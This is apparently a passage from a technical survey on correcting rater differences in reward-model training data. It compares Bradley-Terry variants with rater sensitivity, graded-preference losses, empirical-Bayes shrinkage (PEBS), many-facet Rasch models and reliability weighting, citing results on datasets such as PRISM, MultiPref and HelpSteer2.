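Pooling comparisons from raters who differ in sensitivity can reverse a ranking. Suppose response A is 2 units better than B, and C is 1 unit better than B. Careless raters, who respond to every gap as if it were a fifth of its size, compare A with B, and 60% choose A. Careful raters, who respond as if every gap were twice its size, compare C with B, and 88% choose C. A pooled fit puts A 0.4 above B and C 2 above B, so it ranks C above A, although A is 1 unit better. A similar error arose when Ben scored one response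 and Ana the other, but the cause there was a difference in severity.

Having every rater judge every pair prevents that reversal but still distorts the gaps between responses. In a panel with equal numbers of both kinds of rater, 72% choose the better response when the gap is 1 and 79% when it is 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 72% prefer B to A and 72% prefer C to B, then 86% should prefer C to A, rather than 79%, so no single set of rewards fits these choices exactly.

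One remedy is to give each rater a sensitivity, γ<sub>k</sub>:

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (r_i - r_j)}}$$

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a version that estimates the sensitivities and the rewards together. In the example, sensitivities of 0.2 and 2 would give the correct gaps, with A 2 units above B and C 1 unit above B. But this works only if the comparisons contain evidence that the raters differ. If the careless raters never judged a pair that links them to the careful ones, a small gap and a low sensitivity would explain their choices equally well. The developer also has to fix the overall scale, for example by making the average sensitivity 1, because doubling every γ<sub>k</sub> and halving every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

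CrowdBT, an older variant, instead estimates the probability η<sub>k</sub> that a rater's choice follows the true preference. At η<sub>k</sub> = 0.5 the choices carry no information, and below 0.5 the model reverses them. A negative γ<sub>k</sub> has the same effect. Either model can therefore reverse a consistent dissenter's choices or, if the developer forbids that, give them no weight, as GPA does.

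Estimating a rater's sensitivity also requires many choices from that rater. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models rater quality with prior distributions, which keep the estimates from becoming extreme when someone has judged only a few pairs. But a prior can't determine what a low sensitivity means, because a careful rater with mild opinions may make the same choices as a careless one with strong opinions. Switching from scores to comparisons therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity about Chloe's narrow range.

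### Asking how much better

Developers often try to recover preference strength by offering options such as "slightly better" and "much better". Severity still cancels, but this reintroduces differences in how raters use the scale, since one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* chose among six grades, from response 1 being much better to response 2 being much better. Their agreement on which response was better and by how much was 0.489 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. Most of that rise comes from selecting labels for their similarity, so it doesn't show that the raters shared a scale.

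Individuals are inconsistent too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of the 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" labels were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs labelled "much better".

Strong labels do carry information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited the HelpSteer3 dataset by holding out one rater's vote and looking at pairs where the other raters agreed on which response was better. The stronger their judgements, the more likely the held-out rater was to agree with them. The paper acknowledges that this result cannot show whether strong labels mark larger reward gaps or gaps that are only larger relative to the noise.

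The way a developer uses the grades determines how much a rater's habits matter. Let Δ be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, σ the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, and *m* a strength of 1, 2 or 3. Two common penalties are

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The first, a margin loss, pushes the reward model towards a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the label is stronger. The second, a scaled loss, counts a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. The scaled loss therefore has its own version of the unequal spreads problem, because a rater who habitually writes "much better" has up to three times the influence of one who habitually writes "slightly better".

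Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose the values of *m* by intuition. Their alternative learns the boundaries between grades from the data. The probability that a rater gives grade *g* or higher is

$$P(\text{grade} \ge g) = \sigma(\Delta - \zeta_g)$$

where ζ<sub>g</sub> is the boundary for that grade. All raters share the same boundaries. If one person's boundary for "much better" is really 2 and another's is 4, a gap of 3 earns that label from the first person 73% of the time and from the second only 27%. A developer with enough labels from each rater could estimate individual boundaries, but Afsharrad and colleagues did not try this.

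They trained three language models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, for a total of 12 comparisons. Their main method, with boundaries symmetrical around zero, had the highest average in seven. In one comparison, it reduced the average margin of the reward model's mistakes by 87% relative to ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The 87% figure proves little by itself because rewards have arbitrary units and the method penalises large boundaries, which shrinks all the margins. The number of mistakes, which doesn't depend on units, fell by 35%.

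In one of their robustness tests, they moved between 25% and 100% of the labels by one grade, and the benchmark average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. If pairs reach raters at random, a model that ignores who gave each label would be trained on much the same data if some raters always graded one step too high. Moderate differences in grading habits may therefore do little harm to pair accuracy, though the test is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the gaps.

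Better instructions could also reduce the differences. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. The developer can then use 0.75 as the training target. With the usual loss, only the average target for each pair matters in the long run, so individual habits do no lasting damage if they cancel out across raters, as Liu and colleagues assume. A habit shared by most raters, such as avoiding strong labels, would not cancel out. Raters must also predict what other people prefer instead of reporting their own preference.

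*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) sorts each rater's comparisons by strength and trains the reward model so that its predicted gaps follow the same order, which avoids comparing one person's grades with another's. It assumes only that each rater's clear preferences are stronger than that rater's slight ones. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters and four judgements per pair, this raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by only 0.6 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The gain was not statistically significant over 30 runs. Using agreement among the four raters as the measure of strength raised the score by 3.0 points. Agreement doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the word "slightly", but it requires several judgements of every pair.

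### Ratings and choices for the same responses

Ratings and choices can favour different responses. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both for 500 pairs of responses from a small language model. They converted the 1-to-7 ratings into preferences and found that these disagreed with the direct choices about 60% of the time. The disagreement rate was nearly the same when GPT-3.5 gave the feedback.

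Ties account for most of the disagreement between ratings and choices. In 45% of the human comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of comparisons, and they produced different winners in about a third of those, or 14.2% of the total. Separate groups of 13 people did the rating and the choosing, so differences between people also count as differences between formats. Even within the same format, one person's choice agreed with the verdict of three others on the same pairs only 62.7% of the time, with half credit for some ties.

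Bansal and colleagues also found that the evaluation format affected which reward model looked better. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, then had people compare the chosen responses with another model's answers. The reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. With 553 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between 4.3 and 5.0 is within sampling error.

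A year later, HelpSteer2-Preference made a better-matched comparison by having the same raters score both responses to a prompt and then choose between them. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, far closer than Bansal and colleagues' results would suggest. Scoring first probably encouraged raters to choose consistently with their scores. But when two responses had equal helpfulness scores, the raters preferred one in 45.5% of cases, because a five-point scale cannot record small differences.

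The researchers then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, using either the ratings or 6,766 of the preference pairs. The table gives the reward models' scores on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks that each involve picking the better of two responses.

| Training method | From the language model | From the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 | – |
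| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from the language model differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of roughly half a point. Training on ratings and then on preferences gave a score of 93.7. Moving the weights further in the direction of the second stage, using the best step size found in a search, raised the score to 94.1.

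Uncorrected ratings therefore did as well as comparisons, but the conditions favored ratings. Several people rated each response, and averaging their scores removes some of their individual habits. The same people rated both responses to a prompt, so a rater's severity shifted both scores together, and RewardBench only compares responses to the same prompt. A dataset with one rater per response would be a harder test for uncorrected ratings.

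Training on ratings also produced rewards that can be interpreted individually. The regression model's predictions mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard all training examples that score below a fixed threshold. The final Bradley-Terry model's rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt.

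*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* combines the two kinds of data in a single fit. It estimates the quality of each painting, *q<sub>i</sub>*, from experts' choices, including ties, and subtracts a penalty for straying from their ratings:

$$\lambda\sum_i (q_i - \bar q_i)^2$$

Here *q̄<sub>i</sub>* is the painting's median rating minus 3, the midpoint of the scale, and λ is 0.1. The pairwise choices mainly determine the paintings' order, and the ratings set the zero point and units. Score correction would be useful again in this design, because a harsh panel would lower every anchor it rated.

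### When uncorrected scores still beat rankings

Pairwise comparisons discard all information from scores that different people gave to different responses. Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that such scores retain some information even if nobody knows how the raters use the scale. The proof allows each rater to use any strictly increasing rule for turning quality into scores, including one chosen by an adversary.

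In the simplest case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither rater sees both items, so a method based on rankings can only guess which is better. Suppose Ana would score the better item 60 and the worse one 50, while Ben would score them 40 and 30. If Ana gets the better item, it scores 60 and the worse one scores 30, so the better item is ahead by 30. If Ben gets the better item, it scores 40 and the worse one scores 50, so the better item is behind by 10. Because the assignment is random, choosing the item with the higher score is right half the time.

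The correct gap is the larger one, and this is no accident. The two possible gaps in favour of the better item add up to Ana's difference between the items plus Ben's, and both differences are positive. If one gap points the wrong way, the other must outweigh it. Wang and Shah therefore choose the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the size of the gap *g*:

$$\frac{1 + w(g)}{2}$$

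Here *w* is any increasing function that stays between 0 and 1. With *w*(*g*) = *g*/(20 + *g*), the rule is right 80% of the time after the gap of 30 and 33% of the time after the gap of 10, an average of 57%. They also prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee better than 50%, and neither can averaging the scores of any number of raters.

The gain is small. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the randomised rule was right about 54.5% of the time when one rater's scores were inflated. When both raters used the scale perfectly, it was right only about 62.5% of the time, whereas trusting the scores would have been right every time. The proof requires random assignment and raters who agree about which item is better. Wang and Shah had conference reviewing in mind, and they warn that hurried crowdworkers may give scores that don't match their own rankings. The result gives developers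 a reason to keep the raw scores, which can contain information that the rankings lack, but it doesn't give them a practical training method.

They also quote John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who found reviewer normalisation "significantly harmful". Conference reviewers score only a few papers each, which makes corrections for individual reviewers unreliable.

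### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

When raters truly disagree, a developer may want the reward to equal the average of their individual rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the developer cannot use comparisons even to rank responses by this average without knowing something about who made which choice.

Anonymous pairwise choices don't always show which response has the higher average reward, as two invented populations illustrate. In the first, three-quarters of people prefer response 1 by 1 unit, and the rest prefer response 2 by 5 units. In the second, everyone prefers response 1 by 0.2 units. Response 1 wins 55% of the choices in both, so the populations can't be distinguished with any amount of anonymous data. Yet the average reward is higher for response 2 by 0.5 units in the first population and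 for response 1 by 0.2 units in the second.

With enough data, a reward model fitted to all raters' pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers a response to a random alternative. This ranking can favour a response that nobody likes much. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. The count also depends on which alternatives the developer included. In another example, raising one response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first.

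Linking choices by the same person helps distinguish the two populations. If people judged the same pair twice, with independent errors, 40% of the first population would choose response 1 both times, compared with 30% of the second. Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate how much preferences vary and to correct the training loss approximately.

If every type of rater labels every pair, a developer can train a better reward model by using only the pairs where all types agree. In a simulation with three types of rater, this raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, Shirali and colleagues got these labels by redrawing all three types' choices for each pair until they matched, which would be expensive with real people. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the results may be more practical.

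Averaging Bradley-Terry rewards across people also involves an implicit choice of scale. Each person's rewards are in units of that person's noise, so someone who chooses twice as consistently has reward gaps twice as large and twice the influence on the average. Anonymous comparisons cannot provide a common unit, though scores with rater identities and good anchors could.

### Unanimous preferences that a linear reward overrules

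A reward model can also rank responses differently from its raters because it is too simple to represent their preferences. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, study rewards that are weighted sums of a response's fixed features. Such a reward can violate Pareto optimality, which requires it to rank one response above another whenever every rater does. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires it to rank every pair of responses as the majority does, provided the majority preferences do not form a cycle.

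If three responses are described by a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, any weighted reward puts one of the end responses first or ties all three, even if every rater puts the middle response first. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that Bradley-Terry training and a broad class of similar methods can violate both requirements. They also cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that polynomial rewards of limited degree do not solve the problem.

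Their own remedy adds a separate adjustment, called slack, to each response's linear reward and finds the smallest total slack that satisfies the requirements. If majority preferences form a cycle, it sets some of them aside. New responses have no slack, so after fitting they use only the linear part, which they penalise during fitting for each comparison it gets wrong. They tested this on 500 questions from the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements. The linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 17.51% of the majority and unanimous preferences combined, and 2.24% of the unanimous ones alone. The new method reversed 1.39% of the combined preferences and 0.44% of the unanimous ones. These figures cover the same comparisons used for fitting, so they do not show that the method predicts preferences about new statements better.

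The result applies most directly to developers who train a linear reward on top of a frozen language model. Training the whole network also changes the features, so the reward is less constrained. Correcting the raters' scores would not help in the three-response example, because a straight line fitted to perfectly aligned scores still cannot rank the middle response first.

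## Correcting scores with shrinkage and rater models

Developers who want to keep using scores often find that their raters scored too few of the same responses for GPA. The two main alternatives are shrinkage and the many-facet Rasch model. Shrinkage corrects each rater's scores only as far as that rater's data justify. The Rasch model treats scores as ordered grades and estimates each rater's severity together with the quality of the responses.

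### How shrinkage works

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), starts from a reward model already trained on everyone's preferences. For each rater *k*, it fits a straight line that predicts the rater's score for response *i* from the reward model's output *r<sub>i</sub>*:

$$x_{ki} = a_k + b_k r_i + \varepsilon_{ki}$$

The offset *a<sub>k</sub>* is the rater's baseline. The slope *b<sub>k</sub>* is how many points the rater's score rises when the reward rises by one unit. The reward model can score any response, so it links raters who have no responses in common. Raj trained it on preference pairs, in which severity cancels, so harsh raters did not distort it. Its other errors can still distort comparisons between raters. For example, if it overrates legal advice, a rater who scored mostly legal advice will look harsh.

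A line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, so PEBS blends it with the average line for all raters. For the offset, the blend is

$$\tilde a_k = \omega_k a_k + (1-\omega_k)\,\bar a, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_k}$$

Here τ² is the variance of the true offsets across raters, and *V<sub>k</sub>* is the squared standard error of this rater's estimated offset. The slope has its own weight, calculated in the same way. To estimate τ², PEBS takes the variance of the estimated offsets and subtracts the average *V<sub>k</sub>*, because some of that variance comes from estimation error. If the result is negative, PEBS sets τ² to zero and gives every rater the average offset.

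On PRISM, Raj estimated a τ² of 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for slopes, with a typical prediction error of 23.5 points. Each rater had given between 6 and 144 scores. The table applies these figures to two invented raters, assuming that the rewards for each rater's responses have mean 0 and variance 1.

| | 6 scores | 144 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance *V* | 92.0 | 3.8 |
| Weight on the rater's own offset | 0.56 | 0.97 |
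| Correction if the rater seems 20 points harsh | 11.1 points | 19.4 points |
| Weight on the rater's own slope | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Slope used if the rater's is 2 and the average is 10 | 8.2 | 3.0 |

The weights minimise the expected squared error. For the rater with six scores, the typical error is 9.6 points using the rater's own estimated offset, 10.8 using the average offset and 7.2 using the blend. Slopes shrink more because raters' true slopes differ less relative to the noise. PEBS therefore treats a rater as using a narrow range only when the evidence is strong.

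Shrinkage corrects only for random error, so a low slope may still reflect mild opinions. Raj attributes most of the variation in PRISM's slopes to "between-rater value differences" rather than to noise, so removing that variation could remove real opinions.

### Results on PRISM

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by repeatedly holding out a fifth of the scores and predicting them from the rest.

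| Method | Error in points | Compared with one common line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One common line | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% better |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

Most of the gain came from giving each rater a separate line. Shrinkage reduced the average error by a further 0.4 points and beat the unshrunk lines for 77.3% of raters. Shrunken offsets alone gave a 7.46% improvement, and shrunken slopes alone gave 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward model's outputs, because it depends only on knowing whether a rater tends to score high or low. Severity was therefore the main correctable difference, as it was among Gower's beef judges. A developer could get most of the benefit by shifting each rater's scores without rescaling them.

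Shrinkage beat the common line once each rater had given about five ratings, whereas unshrunk lines needed 20 to match it. At around three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the common line. The weighting formula should never do worse on average if the variances are accurate, so the variance estimates were probably poor in such small samples. Raj advises using the common line until a rater has given five ratings.

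Predictions became worse for 28.1% of raters. The method pulls raters with few scores most strongly towards the average, so if people from under-represented groups contribute fewer scores, it removes more of what distinguishes them. Raj recommends checking for this. Corrections by demographic group would not be a good substitute, since only gender, of six characteristics, was reliably linked to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

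In stricter tests, the improvement fell to 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later scores from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when the test left out whole conversations. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups raters into learned types and fits a line for each type, achieved 8.13% on the conversation test.

Pair accuracy stayed at 0.6834 because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of one rater's responses, and only one rater's shrunken slope was negative. The Bradley-Terry penalty on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, but the median hardly changed, so a minority of raters accounted for the gain. The slopes must have produced this gain, because offsets cancel when one rater compares two responses, although Raj links it to raters with unusual offsets.

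### Other datasets and reward models

On PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%. However, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, so the finding on PRISM that offsets account for most of the improvement may not hold for other datasets. Raj also tried three reward models on both datasets, and all six combinations showed an improvement.

A developer can forecast the gain from a small pilot. For each rater, the expected reduction in squared error is

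$$\tau_a^2\,\omega_a + \tau_b^2\,\operatorname{Var}(r)\,\omega_b$$

where the subscripts refer to the offset and the slope. The forecast for PRISM was 8.43%, close to the actual 8.58%. For MultiPref it was 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. MultiPref's raters chose among five ordered grades, and Raj blames the failure on the method's assumption of normally distributed variation.

The worst failures came from an experiment without real raters. Because HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, Raj treated its five attributes as five "raters" and trained several language models to predict coherence alone. PEBS reduced the error in coherence predictions by 42% with Phi-3-medium but raised it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. When Raj trained the same models on verbosity instead, the coherence error fell by 42% to 43% for all three.

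The two models that failed had predicted nearly the same coherence for every response. Raj does not claim that this caused the failure, but it would make slopes hard to estimate, because a slope's error variance is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. We can learn little about human raters from these results, but they are a reason to check that a reward model's outputs vary before fitting slopes to them.

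*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses shrinkage in a similar way to correct AI judges. It has only five anchors for each scoring rubric, too few to determine a slope, so it shares information across rubrics. It also recommends that developers investigate a judge, instead of continuing to correct its scores, if the slope relating its scores to people's is probably below about 0.3. The same check would suit human raters.

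### Using the lines before training

PEBS normally corrects predictions after training. It takes a reward that applies to everyone and predicts the score a particular rater would give, whereas GPA changes the raters' scores before a reward model learns from them. To use Raj's lines for that purpose, a developer would have to reverse them:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{x_{ki} - \tilde a_k}{\tilde b_k}$$

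Shrinkage matters even more in this direction, because dividing by a small slope magnifies errors. For the rater with six scores in the earlier example, a 10-point difference becomes 5 reward units with the unshrunk slope of 2 and 1.2 with the shrunken slope of 8.2.

The closest Raj came to a correction before training was to relabel PRISM's preference pairs using the corrected reward and train new language models on them. The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. On raters held out of training, pair accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single run and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral-7B over seven runs.

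These are large gains, but the correction may not have caused them. When the slope is positive, a rater's corrected rewards rank two responses in the same order as the uncorrected rewards, so relabelling with the original reward model would have produced practically the same labels. The improvement may have come from replacing inconsistent human choices with a reward model's more consistent ones. Raj does not report relabelling the pairs with uncorrected rewards as a control.

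In another experiment, Raj used reinforcement learning to train a language model against corrected and uncorrected rewards. Performance collapsed with uncorrected rewards once the language model reached a KL divergence of 1 from its starting point, but not with corrected rewards. This is more direct evidence that the size of rewards matters, but it concerns the use of a reward model, not the data for training one.

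### The many-facet Rasch model

J. M. Linacre introduced the many-facet Rasch model in 1989, and researchers now use it widely for performances that several people grade. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI output. Let *P<sub>g</sub>* be the probability that rater *k* gives response *i* grade *g* on attribute *j*. The model is

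$$\log\frac{P_g}{P_{g-1}} = \theta_i - \delta_j - \alpha_k - \kappa_{kg}$$

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is the quality of the response, δ<sub>j</sub> is how hard it is to score well on the attribute, and α<sub>k</sub> is the rater's severity. The threshold κ<sub>kg</sub> determines how readily the rater moves from grade *g* − 1 to grade *g*. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced.

The table shows the model's predictions for three invented raters who grade a response of quality 1 on an attribute of difficulty 0.

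| Rater | Severity | Thresholds | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | −1, 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Harsh | 1 | −1, 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Prefers the middle | 0 | −2, 2 | 4% | 71% | 26% |

A rater with widely spaced thresholds chooses the middle grade more often. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe this relationship in both directions, but they correctly treat a large standard deviation of the thresholds as a sign that a rater prefers the middle grade.

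Severity also has less effect near the ends of the scale. If the grades count as 1, 2 and 3, the harsh rater's average for this response is 0.4 below the ordinary rater's. For an excellent response of quality 5, the gap is only 0.03, because both raters nearly always choose "good". GPA and standardisation would subtract the same number of points from a rater's scores in both cases.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues for this kind of model because treating ordered grades as equally spaced numbers can reverse estimated effects, and more data does not correct the error. The thresholds also show whether the grades work as intended. If a grade's upper threshold lies below its lower one, that grade is never the most likely choice, and merging it with a neighbour may help.

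Agreement statistics can miss such faults. *Rating the Raters* found badly disordered thresholds when nine language models graded whether comments were violent, even though the models agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758).

Raters still need to be linked by shared responses, but the links can be indirect. If Ana and Ben share some responses, and Ben and Chloe share others, the model can compare Ana with Chloe. Because it doesn't estimate rotations, it can work with fewer shared responses than GPA when there are several attributes. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response, with enough overlap to link all the raters.

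### A model trained on corrected scores

Researchers have used this model to correct human scores before training, though not for a reward model. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 people grade 50,070 social media comments on ten questions. Each person graded 26 comments, including six from a common reference set, and four people graded each of the other comments. The reference comments took up 23% of each person's ratings but helped connect all the raters. Each person's batch also covered a wide range of hatefulness, so nobody's severity estimate rested on only mild or only extreme comments.

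The Rasch model combined the ten grades into one corrected score per comment. Kennedy and colleagues then trained language models to predict these scores from the text. The best version predicted the ten grades and then converted them into a score, which correlated with the corrected score at 0.843. A simpler version that predicted the corrected score directly reached 0.839. During training, the researchers also gave the grade-predicting model each rater's severity, so that it could account for who had given each grade.

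This shows that the procedure works at scale and that a model can learn the corrected scores. It does not show that correction helped, because Kennedy and colleagues did not train a comparable model on raw averages. They also judged every model against the corrected scores, which would favour a model trained on them.

### OpenAI's summaries, reranked

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 summarisation study. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, giving 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 sources, mainly language models but also human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

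Agreement between raters was modest, with a weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because many scores were 7, and kappa tends to be low when most scores are the same. For accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time. Three raters were generally lenient and three were generally severe. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also strongly preferred the middle of the scale.

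The correction changed the ranking. By raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models, followed by one trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and even the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

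The study's design makes that explanation doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a lenient rater would have raised every source's scores and had little effect on their order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model to each source, because the data could not support a single model of all the sources. Separate Rasch fits have no common zero point unless the analyst fixes one, and they do not explain how they made the results comparable. They call the analysis a proof of concept, and the new ranking is weak evidence about which models wrote better summaries.

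### Raters who change during the job

The basic Rasch model assumes that all raters distinguish equally well between good and bad responses and that their severity stays constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Each rater has a discrimination parameter, which measures how strongly the rater's grades respond to quality, and a separate severity for each attribute. The model also allows a rater to be unusually harsh or generous towards a specific item. Two other terms describe how the quality of the previous item affects the next grade and how discrimination changes with practice or fatigue.

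The researchers tested the model on 100 people who had each smelled 10 of 58 odours, including two that linked the groups. The participants rated pleasantness, warmth, familiarity and edibility from 0 to 100. Reducing these scores to five grades discarded detail but let the model handle uneven steps.

Mignemi and colleagues compared versions of their model using WAIC, an estimate of prediction error on new data, where lower is better. The complete model scored 9,646, compared with 11,166 for an earlier generalised Rasch model. Nearly all of the improvement came from allowing for raters' individual reactions to particular odours and attributes. Adding order and practice effects lowered WAIC by only 14 points.

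Practice raised average discrimination by about 28% between the first odour and the eighth or ninth. If practice has the same effect when people rate AI responses, a calibration set placed entirely at the start of a job would make raters look less discerning than they later become.

Allowing for a rater's unusual reaction to one item could protect some genuine disagreement. If Ella dislikes one response that everyone else likes, the model can attribute her low grade to that reaction without changing its estimate of her general severity. But it still assumes a single underlying quality. Because discrimination is always positive, the model cannot reverse a consistent dissenter's grades as GPA can, but it may treat them as little more than noise.

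The model's 95% credible intervals show that some of its estimates are very uncertain. Several raters appeared to be strongly influenced by the previous odour, but even their intervals for this effect included zero. Fitting the complete model to only 1,000 pairs of rater and odour took an average of 43 minutes on a laptop processor, so a large feedback project might need a simpler version.

### Weighting raters by reliability

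Developers can also leave the labels on their original scale and give some raters more influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this for preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each pair has a true label, which is that the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each label for each possible true label. The method alternates between estimating the true labels from these tables and updating the tables from the estimated labels.

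A simplified case without ties shows how this can overrule a majority. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. The first chooses response A and the others choose B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

so A has an 80% chance of being the true preference. The method then gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

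On MultiPref, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.55% with ordinary DPO to 38.30%. Estimating the true labels without weighting the pairs gave 37.48%, while weighting without estimating them gave 35.77%, so most of the benefit came from choosing better labels. The estimated share of ties rose from 12% to 29%, and since the method discards ties, it also removed many disputed pairs. The results varied with the language model and benchmark, and a few scores fell slightly.

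Shrinkage could moderate the unstable and often very low reliability scores of raters with few labels. For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues also had no rater identities, so they treated each position in the list of labels as a person. Differences between positions might therefore reflect how the dataset orders its labels rather than how individuals judge.

A careful rater with unusual values can also get a low reliability score, because the method measures reliability by agreement with estimated true labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes using each rater's consistency instead. Its checks include whether the rater gives the same answer later, when the question is reworded, and when the responses are reordered. The developer then multiplies each rater's training loss by the resulting score. This reduces the influence of raters who answer at random, but not of those who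 consistently disagree with the others.

### What GPA adds

The table compares GPA with the two methods that correct scores directly.

| | GPA | PEBS | Many-facet Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap needed | At least *p* + 1 shared responses to align *p* attributes | None, if a reward model can score every response | Enough to connect all raters, directly or through others |
| Ordered grades | Treats steps as equal | Treats steps as equal | Estimates the steps |
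| Uncertainty | None built in | Standard errors for each rater's line | Standard errors or credible intervals for raters and responses |
| Several attributes | Keeps them as separate dimensions | Corrects one score at a time | Usually combines them into one quality |
| Different vocabularies | Can align them | Cannot | Cannot |

PEBS is easier to use when there is one overall score and little overlap between raters, provided a suitable reward model exists. The Rasch model is better suited to coarse grades from a connected set of raters. With either method, the developer doesn't have to work out which end of a map is "better", because both start from a scale with a known direction.

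Of the three, only GPA can correct for a rater who mixes the attributes or uses private terms. PEBS would give Dev's helpfulness scores a new offset and slope, but the scores would still contain some of what Ana calls coherence. The Rasch model can adjust for Dev's severity on each attribute, but this does not separate the mixture either. GPA does not have this advantage over every other method, since multiple factor analysis can also combine private vocabularies.

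Whether this advantage matters depends on what the developer wants. In the earlier example of two raters with swapped attributes, adding each rater's two scores ranks the responses in the order A, B, C, D for both. A Rasch model relies on such totals when everyone has scored everything, so it could recover the order without detecting the swap. Dev's case is harder because Ana's totals for responses 1 and 4 are 140 and 100, while Dev's are 112 and 128, so the two raters disagree about which is better until a rotation aligns their scores.

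Real attributes may be too closely related for rotation to help. In the summarisation data, the four attributes had an average internal consistency of 0.85, where 1 means they all measure the same thing. That leaves little reliable evidence for estimating a rotation with GPA.

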